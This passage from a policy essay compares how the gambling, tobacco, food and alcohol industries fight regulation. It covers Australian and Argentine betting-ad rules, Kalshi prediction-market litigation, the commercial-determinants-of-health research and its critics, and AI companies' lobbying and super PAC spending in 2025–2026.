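| Around live sport | Banned for an hour on either side of broadcasts | Banned from 15 minutes before to 5 minutes after, 5 am to 8.30 pm |
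| Other daytime television | Banned from 6 am to 10 pm in the third phase | Up to three advertisements an hour, 5 am to 8.30 pm |
| Everything else | Banned after three years | No general ban |

A television channel with no live sport or children's programmes could still show 46 betting advertisements between 5 am and 8.30 pm, and more in the evening. After earlier limits on advertising during live sport, introduced in 2018, Australia's media regulator found that advertisements moved to later hours and that the total on television and radio went up, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Gambling advertising*, a briefing written before the new law. This was one reason the Murphy committee wanted a complete ban.

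The law is still much stricter than what came before. It bans betting logos on players' uniforms and betting promotions by celebrities and athletes. The opposition negotiated amendments that made it tougher, including a longer gap before live sport and a requirement that companies stop sending inducements to customers who show signs of a gambling problem, according to Senet's *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026). Opposition senator Sarah Henderson praised the result for "respecting the millions of Australians who gamble responsibly". She used the industry's language while supporting more regulation, so that language doesn't always lead politicians to regulate less.

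Argentina's legislature went further. On 26 November 2026 its Senate voted 72 to 0 to ban betting advertisements in the media, online and in stadiums, with an exception for licensed gaming halls and betting shops. The law also bans welcome bonuses and makes football clubs revise their sponsorship deals. MercoPress' *Argentina bans online betting advertising, including in football and on social media* (2026) reports that the bill had waited in the Senate for two years but passed without changes. The Catholic Church had called for its approval. The betting companies lost on the text, but they may still be able to influence the deadline for sponsorship deals, because the government has yet to write the detailed rules.

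### Jobs, illegal sites and personal choice

The gambling industry's best practical argument is that strict rules push customers to illegal sites, which pay no Australian tax and ignore the country's self-exclusion register. In August 2024 Kai Cantwell, the head of Australia's online gambling association, said a total advertising ban would drive gamblers "into the arms of illegal offshore providers". He cited figures from a lobby group for betting companies.

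The Australian gambling researcher Samantha Thomas cited evidence against Cantwell from Spain, which restricted gambling advertising without banning online gambling. According to that evidence, the Spanish regulator found that gamblers did not move to illegal operators afterwards. Australia's experience also counts against Cantwell, because heavy legal advertising there did not keep people away from illegal sites. The government says the illegal market has been growing faster than the legal one and could be worth A$5 billion by 2029. It was growing while broadcasters in the larger cities and on national networks carried over a million gambling advertisements in a single year.

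Neither finding proves that a complete ban would be safe. Spain is one country, and some gamblers may use advertisements to learn which companies are licensed. But the argument is probably weaker against advertising limits than against rules that change the product. Someone who sees fewer advertisements can still place the same bet on the same legal site. By contrast, after Australia bans online keno, a fast lottery-style game, people who want to play it online will have to find an illegal site.

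Broadcasters say they need the advertising money to provide free programmes, and sports leagues say a loss of income would hurt grassroots clubs. Tobacco companies and the sports they sponsored made a similar prediction when Western Australia tried to ban tobacco advertising in 1983. After the ban, major events found new sponsors, some of them in government. A government can offer to replace lost sponsorship, but taxpayers pay for this unless the government taxes the industry. One industry representative in the Australian interviews said there was no truth in claims that reform would lead to job losses.

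Data can't settle the argument about personal choice. Most people who bet don't ruin themselves, and many resent being told how to spend their money. But 15% of Australian adults were experiencing gambling harm or at risk of it in 2024. Being at risk is not the same as being harmed, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that gambling affects only a tiny minority. Advertising limits also restrict choice less than a ban on betting would, because people can still bet. They also reduce the number of reminders seen by people who are trying to stop.

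### Prediction markets

American prediction markets claim that their product isn't gambling. On Kalshi, the best-known of them, a customer might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a certain team wins. A bookmaker would call this a bet, but Kalshi calls it a swap, a type of financial contract, because customers trade with each other and not against the company. Kalshi is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees such contracts, and argues that federal law therefore overrides state gambling laws.

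State licences bring taxes, age limits and advertising rules, so the companies have a lot to gain if the argument succeeds. The soda companies needed a new law to override local rules, but these companies could rely on an existing one if judges accepted their reading of it. The federal regulator, the CFTC, is also on their side. It has sued 12 states to defend its authority, according to UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi*.

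Courts disagree over whether a contract on a sports result is a swap, which the law defines to include contracts on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Nearly any football match has some financial consequence, for example for nearby bars. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the event itself has to be financial, like a change in interest rates (National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Deepens Circuit Split* (2026)). A judge in Chicago required only a concrete and material link to such a consequence, and found that contracts on sports results probably qualified, according to Holland & Knight's *Illinois Ruling Suggests States Can Still Tax Prediction Markets, But Design Matters* (2026).

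The second question is whether federal law displaces state gambling law even if the contracts are swaps. The Sixth Circuit said it doesn't, partly because Kalshi could obey both sets of laws by blocking customers in particular places, as other companies already do. But the Chicago judge thought Illinois's rules would force Kalshi to build a separate market for one state.

| Court | Date in 2026 | State | Who won |
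|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | April | New Jersey | Kalshi |
| Ninth Circuit | August | Nevada | The state |
| Sixth Circuit | September | Ohio and Tennessee | The states |
| Federal district court, Chicago | October | Illinois | Kalshi, Coinbase and the CFTC |
| Fourth Circuit | November | Maryland | The state |

ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* reports the Third Circuit's decision, and CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reports the Ninth Circuit's. CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* reports that the Maryland decision was two to one and that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Kalshi's spokesperson said judges could not agree on why the company was wrong. Several of these rulings decide only whether a state can enforce its law while the case continues.

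Kalshi says that different rules in each state would be unworkable. The Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets Should Not Be Subject to Fragmented Regulation* argues that a national market needs one set of rules, and that the CFTC already checks exchanges for manipulation and insider trading. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, replies that federal commodities rules were never designed to protect gamblers. Preventing insider trading does not by itself protect people who can't stop betting. State law requires betting companies to avoid deceptive advertising and stop marketing to people at risk.

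The states have a financial interest of their own, since they collect tax from licensed bookmakers. New Jersey asked the Supreme Court in September to take its case (Allyn, 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Ohio and 38 other states supported the request, along with a Native American tribe and the National Football League (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Tribes run casinos that compete with online betting, so their support comes from commercial interest as well as concern for gamblers.

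States have acted without waiting for the Supreme Court. In October Utah brought 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders. In New York, Kalshi agreed to keep people under 21 out of its sports markets while a lawsuit continues (Setty, 2026, *Judge Bars Kalshi Sports Trades For New Yorkers Under 21*). The CFTC has proposed a rule that would explicitly count event contracts as swaps. That could help the companies argue that their contracts are swaps, but it would not be enough in the Sixth Circuit, where the judges held that state gambling law would apply even if they were.

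## Reviews across industries and their critics

Cigarette makers, drinks companies and bookmakers have all gone to court, paid for research and asked one level of government to overrule another. Researchers who study the commercial determinants of health see these tactics as a common "playbook". Critics reply that much the same tactics are available to anyone who wants to change a law.

### A field that keeps widening

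The idea of "commercial determinants" of health is older than the term. According to Mialon, Jahiel and Babor wrote in 2007 of "industrial epidemics" in which corporations spread disease. *The Founder*, an essay on greed and health, credits Gerard Hastings with arguing in 2012 that public health should pay as much attention to "commercial determinants" as to social ones. A year later, Robert West and Theresa Marteau defined commercial determinants as "factors that influence health which stem from the profit motive".

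That definition covers a company that profits by making people healthier. In 2016 the political scientist Ilona Kickbusch and her co-authors limited the definition to the ways private companies promote products and choices that damage health. A series of papers in *The Lancet* widened it again in 2023. *How Could We Establish Monitoring and Surveillance of Health-Harming Corporations* (Gilmore, Alebshehy and Bialous, 2024) quotes the new version as "the systems, practices, and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity", which includes vaccine makers as well as distillers. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a 2023 guide for reviewers, accepts that any industry could belong in the field.

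Most researchers still study the same few industries. *Defining the commercial determinants of health*, a 2020 review, found that the literature covered food most often, tobacco and alcohol frequently, and gambling much less. In November 2025 *The Lancet* published three papers on ultra-processed food, such as soft drinks and packaged snacks, that named companies' political activity as a main obstacle to regulation. A 2026 review of German research, *Commercial determinants of health*, found that only 15 of 136 relevant articles used the field's name. The researchers behind these articles worked in largely separate groups and rarely compared industries.

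The wider definition could help settle the argument about the playbook, because researchers who study only harmful companies can't tell whether harmless ones behave differently. So far, few researchers have used it to compare the two.

### Counting the deaths

Gilmore and colleagues cite an estimate that tobacco, fossil fuels, ultra-processed food and alcohol account for at least a third of the world's deaths each year. In 2024, the World Health Organization put the toll at 19 million a year, according to *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities*. Gambling usually appears with tobacco, alcohol and food in research on lobbying, but it is not one of the four industries counted here.

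Estimates of this kind compare the number of deaths that occurred with the number expected if people had not been exposed to the product. Suppose a disease would kill 100 people a year in a town where nobody used a certain product. A fifth of the town then starts using it, which triples their risk. Each year, 80 non-users still die of the disease, but 60 users die instead of 20. The product is responsible for 40 of the 140 deaths, or 29%. The general formula for this share is p(r − 1) / [1 + p(r − 1)], where p is the proportion of people who use the product and r is their risk relative to non-users.

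This calculation assumes that the product causes the extra risk, and that without it users would die at the same rate as everyone else. If users switched to a substitute that doubled their risk, removing the product would save 20 lives instead of 40. A soda drinker who switches to fruit juice, for example, still consumes a lot of sugar. The second assumption is hardest to accept for fossil fuels. The air pollution they cause kills people, but they also heat homes and power hospitals, and losing them without a replacement would cause many other deaths. People need some salt, so the comparison for salt is with a low intake instead of none.

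Adding up the deaths attributed to each product also gives too high a total if it ignores overlap, because one death can have several causes. If smoking accounts for 30% of deaths from a disease and poor diet for 40%, and the two risks multiply, removing both would prevent 58% of the deaths, not 70%. These are early deaths, and the count alone doesn't show how many years each person lost.

The 19 million deaths cannot all be blamed on private companies, because some people drink home-made alcohol and a Chinese state monopoly makes nearly half the world's cigarettes. More importantly, the figure measures harm from products, not from politics. To estimate how many people died because of lobbying, researchers would have to work out which laws would have passed without it and how many deaths those laws would have prevented. This can be done roughly for Scotland's delayed minimum price. The figure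 shows why the subject matters, but it is not evidence of how companies behave.

### One list for four industries

Ulucanlar and colleagues tried to describe the political activity of the tobacco, alcohol, food and gambling industries in a single scheme. They screened 249 publications and kept 35. Eleven of these proposed a way of classifying what companies do, and the other 24 applied one. The team also interviewed seven people who had used the earlier classifications, held two workshops with nine participants each, and tried the new scheme on seven case studies.

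They produced two lists, one of the ways companies describe an issue (framing) and one of what companies do about it (action). The table gives an example of each strategy. Most of the examples come from *The case for developing a cohesive systems approach to research* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2021), which used earlier versions of the lists to compare the same four industries.

| Type | Strategy | Example |
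|---|---|---|
| Framing | Present companies as responsible | Tobacco companies promote their part in a "smoke-free future" |
| Framing | Question the motives of people who want regulation | An Australian think tank put plain cigarette packets on its list of the worst "nanny state" policies |
| Framing | Blame the harm on a minority | Gambling companies talk about "problem" gamblers |
| Framing | Recommend education and voluntary codes | Diageo, a drinks company, pays for plays about alcohol in schools |
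| Framing | Predict that a law will backfire | Gambling companies say limits will send customers to illegal sites |
| Action | Gain access to policymakers | A British official who had worked on a voluntary alcohol scheme took a leading role at an alcohol industry body |
| Action | Use the law | Whisky producers sued over Scotland's minimum price |
| Action | Manufacture public support | Knai and colleagues list the Center for Consumer Freedom as a front group for food, alcohol and tobacco companies |
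| Action | Shape the evidence | The gambling industry offered a researcher £10,000 to report that gambling problems were a minor issue |
| Action | Take over public health work | Philip Morris International pledged $1 billion over 12 years to a foundation that promotes "tobacco harm reduction" |
| Action | Manage reputations | Nestlé and the brewer AB InBev sat on the steering committee of a UN-backed water scheme |

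Ulucanlar and colleagues report that all four industries used most of the listed claims and practices, although only two of the 35 papers they reviewed dealt with gambling. Their method made this result likely. The four classifications that other researchers had used were closely related, since the two for food were adapted from the two for tobacco. Someone who checks a soda company's website against a list of tobacco tactics will find matches, but could miss tactics that tobacco companies never used.

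Still, researchers sometimes reported that the lists did not fit. One team applied a tobacco scheme to alcohol companies and road safety. Tobacco companies usually predicted disaster, but the team found that the alcohol companies did not. They instead supported measures that would hardly affect sales, such as education campaigns. Other users of the lists added their own categories.

The breadth of the final lists is a bigger problem. One framing entry is that companies "support the proposed policy", so a company matches the scheme whether it fights a law or backs it. Ulucanlar and colleagues also call companies both highly predictable and "hyper-adaptable", meaning that they change positions and methods to suit the situation. Companies do contradict themselves, for instance by calling the same policy too heavy-handed in one place and too simplistic in another. But a scheme that fits every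 response can't show that an industry behaves unusually.

### Shared owners and shared advisers

If the four industries do act alike, one reason may be that the same companies have often operated in more than one of them. Philip Morris and a rival cigarette maker, RJ Reynolds, began moving into soft drinks in the 1960s. When Knai and colleagues examined business links in 2021, Philip Morris's successor, Altria, owned a wine company and about 10% of AB InBev, which owned a Pepsi distributor. British American Tobacco was a corporate partner of a poker machine maker. An earlier study of company boards, which Knai and colleagues cite, found that alcohol companies connected the tobacco and food industries.

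Knai and colleagues chose these links as illustrations, so these examples don't show how common such links are. A shareholding also doesn't prove that anyone passed on political advice, and internal documents are better evidence of that. *Can internal tobacco industry documents be useful*, a study of British alcohol companies, finds that joint ownership led companies to combine some functions and exchange ideas about strategy. *The emperor has no clothes*, which summarizes a research programme on the alcohol industry, reports that alcohol and tobacco companies were in close contact from the 1950s as they worked out how to use research funding. *Strategies to expand corporate autonomy*, a review of reviews, finds six strategies common to the tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks industries. It attributes much of the overlap to links of this kind, including the use of the same public relations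 firms.

Companies in different industries may use similar tactics because they copied each other or because they face similar pressure. If they copied each other, companies with common owners or advisers should resemble each other more than unconnected companies do, and a tactic should spread after the connection forms. If pressure alone explains the resemblance, connections should make little difference. The documents show that some copying took place between the tobacco and alcohol industries, but nobody has yet measured how much of the overall similarity it explains.

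### Snowdon's objection

*The Corporate Playbook* (Snowdon, 2025) argues that the resemblance means very little. Christopher Snowdon works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, and writes Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, the blog that criticized the trials of industry messages. The institute doesn't publish a full list of donors, but the *BMJ* and British newspapers have reported that British American Tobacco and other tobacco companies have given it money. Snowdon's paper doesn't mention this. The funding doesn't make his argument wrong, but readers should know about it, particularly in a dispute about hidden industry funding.

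Researchers who criticise these industries have backers too. Ulucanlar and colleagues disclosed funding from a Bloomberg Philanthropies programme set up to oppose the tobacco industry, and Michael Bloomberg helped pay for Berkeley's soda tax campaign.

Snowdon mainly objects that the studies have no control group. None of the 35 papers that Ulucanlar and colleagues reviewed compared these industries with a harmless one. Researchers who looked at other industries found the same tactics among drug makers, Uber Eats in Australia and road lobbyists in New Zealand. Snowdon concludes that any industry would probably use these tactics under similar political pressure.

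Snowdon then uses health campaigners as his own control group. In the years before England banned smoking in public places in 2007, the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health lobbied ministers, produced research to answer particular political objections and built a coalition. Its staff wrote openly about their plan to "split the opposition" by separating pubs and restaurants from the tobacco industry. They also worked with a trade union law firm to warn employers that staff might sue. Snowdon matches these steps to five of the six tactics in an influential list from tobacco research, and finds no sign of the sixth, financial incentives for politicians.

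He also notices that researchers describe the same conduct differently depending on who does it. One article on the failed campaign for minimum alcohol pricing in England had "vested interests" in its title. Another article, which shared an author with the first, praised the "political sophistication" of the health advocates in the successful campaign for the same policy in Ireland.

Snowdon's last objection is that the lists of tactics don't predict who will win. Companies lobby and form alliances whether they win or lose. In one New Zealand study, the food industry opposed 17 of a parliamentary committee's 19 proposals on obesity. The government rejected most of the 19, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had sided with industry. But ministers might have rejected the proposals because they thought them unpopular or expensive. A list of tactics may still help a campaigner prepare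 for what a company will do next, even if it doesn't explain why laws pass or fail.

### How far the objection goes

Snowdon is right about the missing control group, but his own conclusion is also untested, so the question remains open. If the categories are too broad to distinguish a cigarette company from a food delivery service, finding both in the same categories doesn't show that they act alike. "Commissioning research", for example, covers both a medical college gathering evidence on passive smoking and Philip Morris paying for a review whose conclusion changed after the company's executives commented on the draft.

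The same thing happens in his comparison with campaigners. He pairs the industry tactic of building support, which includes creating front groups, with health groups "mobilising" supporters. His examples from the smoking ban show alliances and media work, but no front group. He also pairs attempts to discredit opponents with efforts to expose false claims by industry. Whether those are the same depends on whether the accusation is true.

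Lobbying records give firmer support to his point about money. Chung, Cullerton and Lacy-Nichols (2024) found in *Mapping the Lobbying Footprint of Harmful Industries* that the four industries spent $3.26 billion on federal lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2020, or 5.7% of all lobbying expenditure.

| Industry | Lobbying, 1998–2020 (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ultra-processed food | $1.15 billion |
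| Gambling | $817 million |
| Tobacco | $755 million |
| Alcohol | $541 million |

Drug companies and other makers of health products spent about $4.7 billion on lobbying between 1999 and 2018, more than all four together. Their products mostly help people, so heavy lobbying is not a sign that a product is harmful. Spending also seems to rise when legislation threatens an industry. Tobacco companies spent over $110 million in 1998, when Congress was considering a major tobacco bill, and about $35 million the next year. Food companies' spending peaked in 2009, when senators were discussing a soda tax to help pay for health reform.

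Other figures from Chung and colleagues suggest that not every company would join in. Of the 121 companies with the largest market shares in food, alcohol and tobacco, only 65 appeared in the lobbying records. Some of the others may have left lobbying to trade associations, and the team may have missed a few that lobbied under different names. Even so, many large companies apparently let others lobby for them, as Olson's theory of collective action would predict.

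If Snowdon is right, researchers have less reason to treat these four industries as special, but the pattern applies more widely. A technology company facing a costly rule would then behave in much the same way, however useful its products were.

### Money, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Researchers in the field have three main replies. One is that the two sides are unequal in power. Knai and colleagues reject the assumption that interest groups have roughly equal power, since some multinational companies have annual sales larger than many national economies. The soda industry's 178-to-1 advantage in Washington State supports their view. But the advantage varies from one fight to the next, and in Berkeley health campaigners had a billionaire's help. An imbalance of money is also a reason to limit spending by anyone, not only by companies that sell harmful products.

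Secrecy is a better reason to treat companies differently. Ulucanlar and colleagues place corporate tactics on a scale from covert (bribes and front groups) to open (media campaigns), with sponsored research and lobbying in between. Snowdon accepts part of this. He thinks the tobacco story was scandalous because executives suppressed evidence and hid what they knew, but he sees "little to no evidence" that food, alcohol or gambling companies did the same.

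That goes too far, given the sugar industry's unpublished rat experiment and the hidden contacts with alcohol companies over the trial of moderate drinking. This evidence is much weaker than the case against tobacco, but researchers have seen far fewer of the other industries' files.

*Public-Private Partnerships With Unhealthy Commodity Industries* argues that companies have a clear conflict of interest in preventing disease when they make money from products that contribute to it. Snowdon's remaining reply is that health campaigners are an interest group with biases of their own. They do have careers and reputations at stake, and their funders have favourite causes. But a heart charity could survive by turning to salt or exercise if soda were found to be harmless, whereas a soda company has much more to lose if soda is found to be harmful.

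These replies matter because some researchers want governments to exclude certain industries from policymaking. SPECTRUM's *Commercial Determinants Of Health*, a summary from a British research consortium, recommends that policymakers treat the food, gambling and alcohol industries this way, as they do the tobacco industry. Snowdon warns that officials would write worse laws without information from companies, and points out that governments needed to talk to drug makers during the pandemic.

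The fact that industries use similar tactics doesn't justify excluding them, since campaigners use many of the same tactics. A conflict of interest is a good reason to keep a company from drafting the rules for its own product or choosing the studies behind them. It is a weaker reason to stop the company from giving evidence in public under its own name, where others can check it. Industries also differ in how much society needs them. Most people interviewed for *Power and Other Commercial Determinants of Health* thought food, alcohol and gambling were less harmful than tobacco, and they saw food as the most necessary.

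### The comparison nobody has made

A fair test would match harmful industries with harmless ones that face an equally costly rule. Researchers might compare soda companies facing a tax with solar panel installers facing a cut in what their customers earn from selling electricity. Both would lose sales, but only soda causes tooth decay. The industries should also be similar in size and number of companies. Because almost every industry lobbies, researchers would then record more specific acts, such as hiding the funding of a campaign group or shelving an unwelcome study.

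Good matches would be hard to find, because governments seldom try to reduce sales of a harmless product, and its makers rarely face the kind of threat that a tobacco tax poses to a cigarette company. Harmful industries might therefore fight regulation more often because they face more of it, even if other industries would do the same in their place.

The comparison also needs campaigns that failed. If researchers found front groups in eight of ten fights that industries won, this would not suggest that the groups helped if they also appeared in eight of ten defeats. Even a real difference between wins and defeats could mislead, because companies may create front groups mainly for fights they expect to lose. Researchers who started from a full list of bills would at least include the defeats and the cases in which an industry did nothing.

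Australian researchers have begun to collect suitable data. *A proposal for systematic monitoring of the commercial determinants of health* describes a pilot that sorted records of lobbying meetings into those with harmful industries, those with health advocates and all others. The last group includes meetings with harmless industries, which could be separated out. *Lobbying by omission* compared harmful industries with public health groups in Australia's registers of lobbyists. Only 22 of the 222 leading companies in harmful industries appeared in the registers, and three lobbying firms had worked for both sides at some time. The registers don't record what individual lobbyists did for each client, so they can't show whether a company and a health charity that hired the same firm asked it to do the same things.

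## The political record of AI companies

The political record of AI companies gives some support to Snowdon's view that any industry will fight a costly rule. Their trade associations want Congress to override state AI laws, just as soda companies wanted state legislatures to override city soda taxes. But most of the recent attempts to override state AI laws came from the Trump administration, and people in the AI industry disagree about what the law should require.

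### The fight over state AI laws

The table separates what companies did from what officials did. Most of its entries come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Republicans in Congress | Proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
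| December 2025 | President Trump | Signed an executive order against state AI laws | A task force to challenge them in court |
| February 2026 | White House | Opposed an AI bill in Utah | The bill died |
| March 2026 | White House | Asked Congress for one national standard | No statute so far |
| March–May 2026 | CCIA, a technology trade association | Opposed an AI bill in Connecticut | The governor signed it |
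| By May 2026 | xAI and the Justice Department | Sued over Colorado's AI act | Colorado rewrote it before any ruling |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Proposed a statement that federal law can override state AI laws | Still a proposal |

After the Senate vote, supporters of the ban tried to attach a similar measure to a defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump's order, which needed no vote, set up the task force and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The FTC's proposed statement would treat a law like Colorado's as void wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

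Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act. The state replaced it with an act that mainly requires companies to give people notice, and EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Yukon dropped its cancer warning on alcohol under a similar legal threat. But the lawsuits may not fully explain Colorado's change, because its legislators may have had their own doubts about the original act.

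CCIA lobbied under its own name. It testified against the Connecticut bill and, after the legislature passed it, unsuccessfully asked the governor for a veto. It also published an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. If overriding the laws sped up adoption only half as much as CCIA assumes, and the revenue fell in proportion, the saving would be about $320 billion.

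In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft law that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. The country's main union federation and several consumer groups objected to the preemption of state law.

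Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary that changed this to floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

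A floor would give companies much less than they asked for, since they would still have to follow every stricter state law. Courts would also find it hard to decide whether some state laws were stricter. For example, the June draft set a 15-day deadline for reporting most serious incidents. If a state required reports within five days but covered fewer companies, a judge would have to decide whether its law was more or less protective.

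### Chatbots and children

Companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or romantic partners, are the AI products most like slot machines and cigarettes, because a company can profit from a user's attachment to them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that part of the Utah bill would have made the largest developers publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

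The letter does not show that a company asked for it, or that the White House objected to protecting children, because the bill also covered public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. A month later, the White House said in its framework for Congress that states should still be able to enforce laws of "general applicability" that protect children, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). That wording would cover a law against deceiving children that applies to every business, but it might not cover a law written only for companion chatbots.

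The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it separately preserves state protections for minors. State legislators still have reason to worry about how courts would read such exemptions. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the earlier draft's preemption clause in court.

Meta has put the most company money into state politics, where many chatbot rules would be made. It planned to spend $65 million through its own two super PACs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta aimed partly to counter state regulation of AI. Meta makes chatbots as well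 as social media, so it has an obvious interest in these rules, but the spending total doesn't show which bills it wanted to stop.

The two largest political groups in the AI debate both say they support protecting children online. That is weak evidence of restraint, since opposing child safety would be very unpopular. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, compares campaigning against chatbots that endanger children to campaigning against tobacco companies in the 1990s. A company also gives up little by publishing a child protection plan. A daily limit on teenagers' time with companion chatbots would reduce use directly, much as a soda tax reduces sales. Companies' response to such a limit would be much stronger evidence than their support for child safety in general.

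### Who paid for the election campaigns

Leading the Future, the larger of those two groups by announced funds, began in August 2025 and favours a single national law. It says it raised $125 million that year. Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The network also includes a nonprofit, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave at least $25 million. These gifts came mostly from individuals who own or invest in AI companies, not from the companies themselves.

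Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's political campaign, and this time we can trace the copying to particular people. Andreessen and Horowitz are also among the largest donors to Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people who run Leading the Future, is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

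Public First, on the other side, wants stricter rules and more freedom for states. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, disclosed giving it $20 million. A spokesman said the money was only for educating the public about AI policy, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Scripps News puts Anthropic's contribution much higher, at half of the $80 million the group had raised.

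Restricting how a group can use a gift may not matter much. Suppose a group has $40 million and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education, the group can spend all its original $40 million on elections. Readers who distrust Leading the Future because of its donors therefore have reason to ask about Public First's donors too.

Leading the Future has been less open about its spending than about its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained in May that the group's Republican and Democratic committees had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two companies that were registered in Delaware on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that this arrangement hid who produced the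 advertisements.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was a lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI systems. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent about $8 million to defeat him. Its advertisements hardly dealt with AI and instead attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works with the federal immigration agency, although one of Palantir's founders donated to Leading the Future. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work with the agency. The soda industry had used a similar tactic in Washington State, where it campaigned about groceries rather than soda.

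Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who led by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted. But Bores also had a lot of AI money behind him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports more than $19 million from super PACs that favour AI safety, over $13 million of it from the Public First network. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who spent at least $10 million backing him.

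Bores may have gained from the attack, which made him nationally known and brought in donations. Traders on Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and a 31% chance the day before the vote, though his chances might have risen more without the attack. We therefore can't conclude from his defeat alone that Leading the Future's $8 million caused it.

### What a win rate measures

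NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and that 41 of them won in November, with two races still undecided. The group had spent at least $54 million. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and ten of its 17 candidates won.

Leading the Future's 85% win rate doesn't show that its money was effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect 42 of the 48 to win, even if its money changes nothing. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that its money was less effective either, since a group that enters harder races will lose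 more often.

Most of the money went to primaries, which can be close even when the seat is safe in November. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS cites. By the end of June, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost, CNBC found. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. The money may have helped these candidates win, or both groups may have picked candidates who were already likely to win. Testing this would require comparing them with similar candidates who got no help.

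Even a candidate who wins because of a group's money may not vote the way the group wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails to make AI development careful and transparent.

But a campaign can also influence politicians it never targets. Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat one senator in 2024, and a lobbyist for an AI safety group told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared of a repeat. Win rates don't count legislators who quietly drop a bill out of such fear. This year legislators also have a reason to fear voters, since two-thirds of those in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The new Congress's votes on AI bills should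 make it clearer whether legislators fear donors or voters more.

Opponents of AI regulation need fewer Senate votes than its supporters do, because most bills need 60 votes to pass. Democrats will have 56 seats, so even if they all agree, they will need at least four Republicans to pass an AI law.

Pressure can also come from a company's own employees. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew the offer after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Companies that depend on scarce researchers may have to consider their political views.

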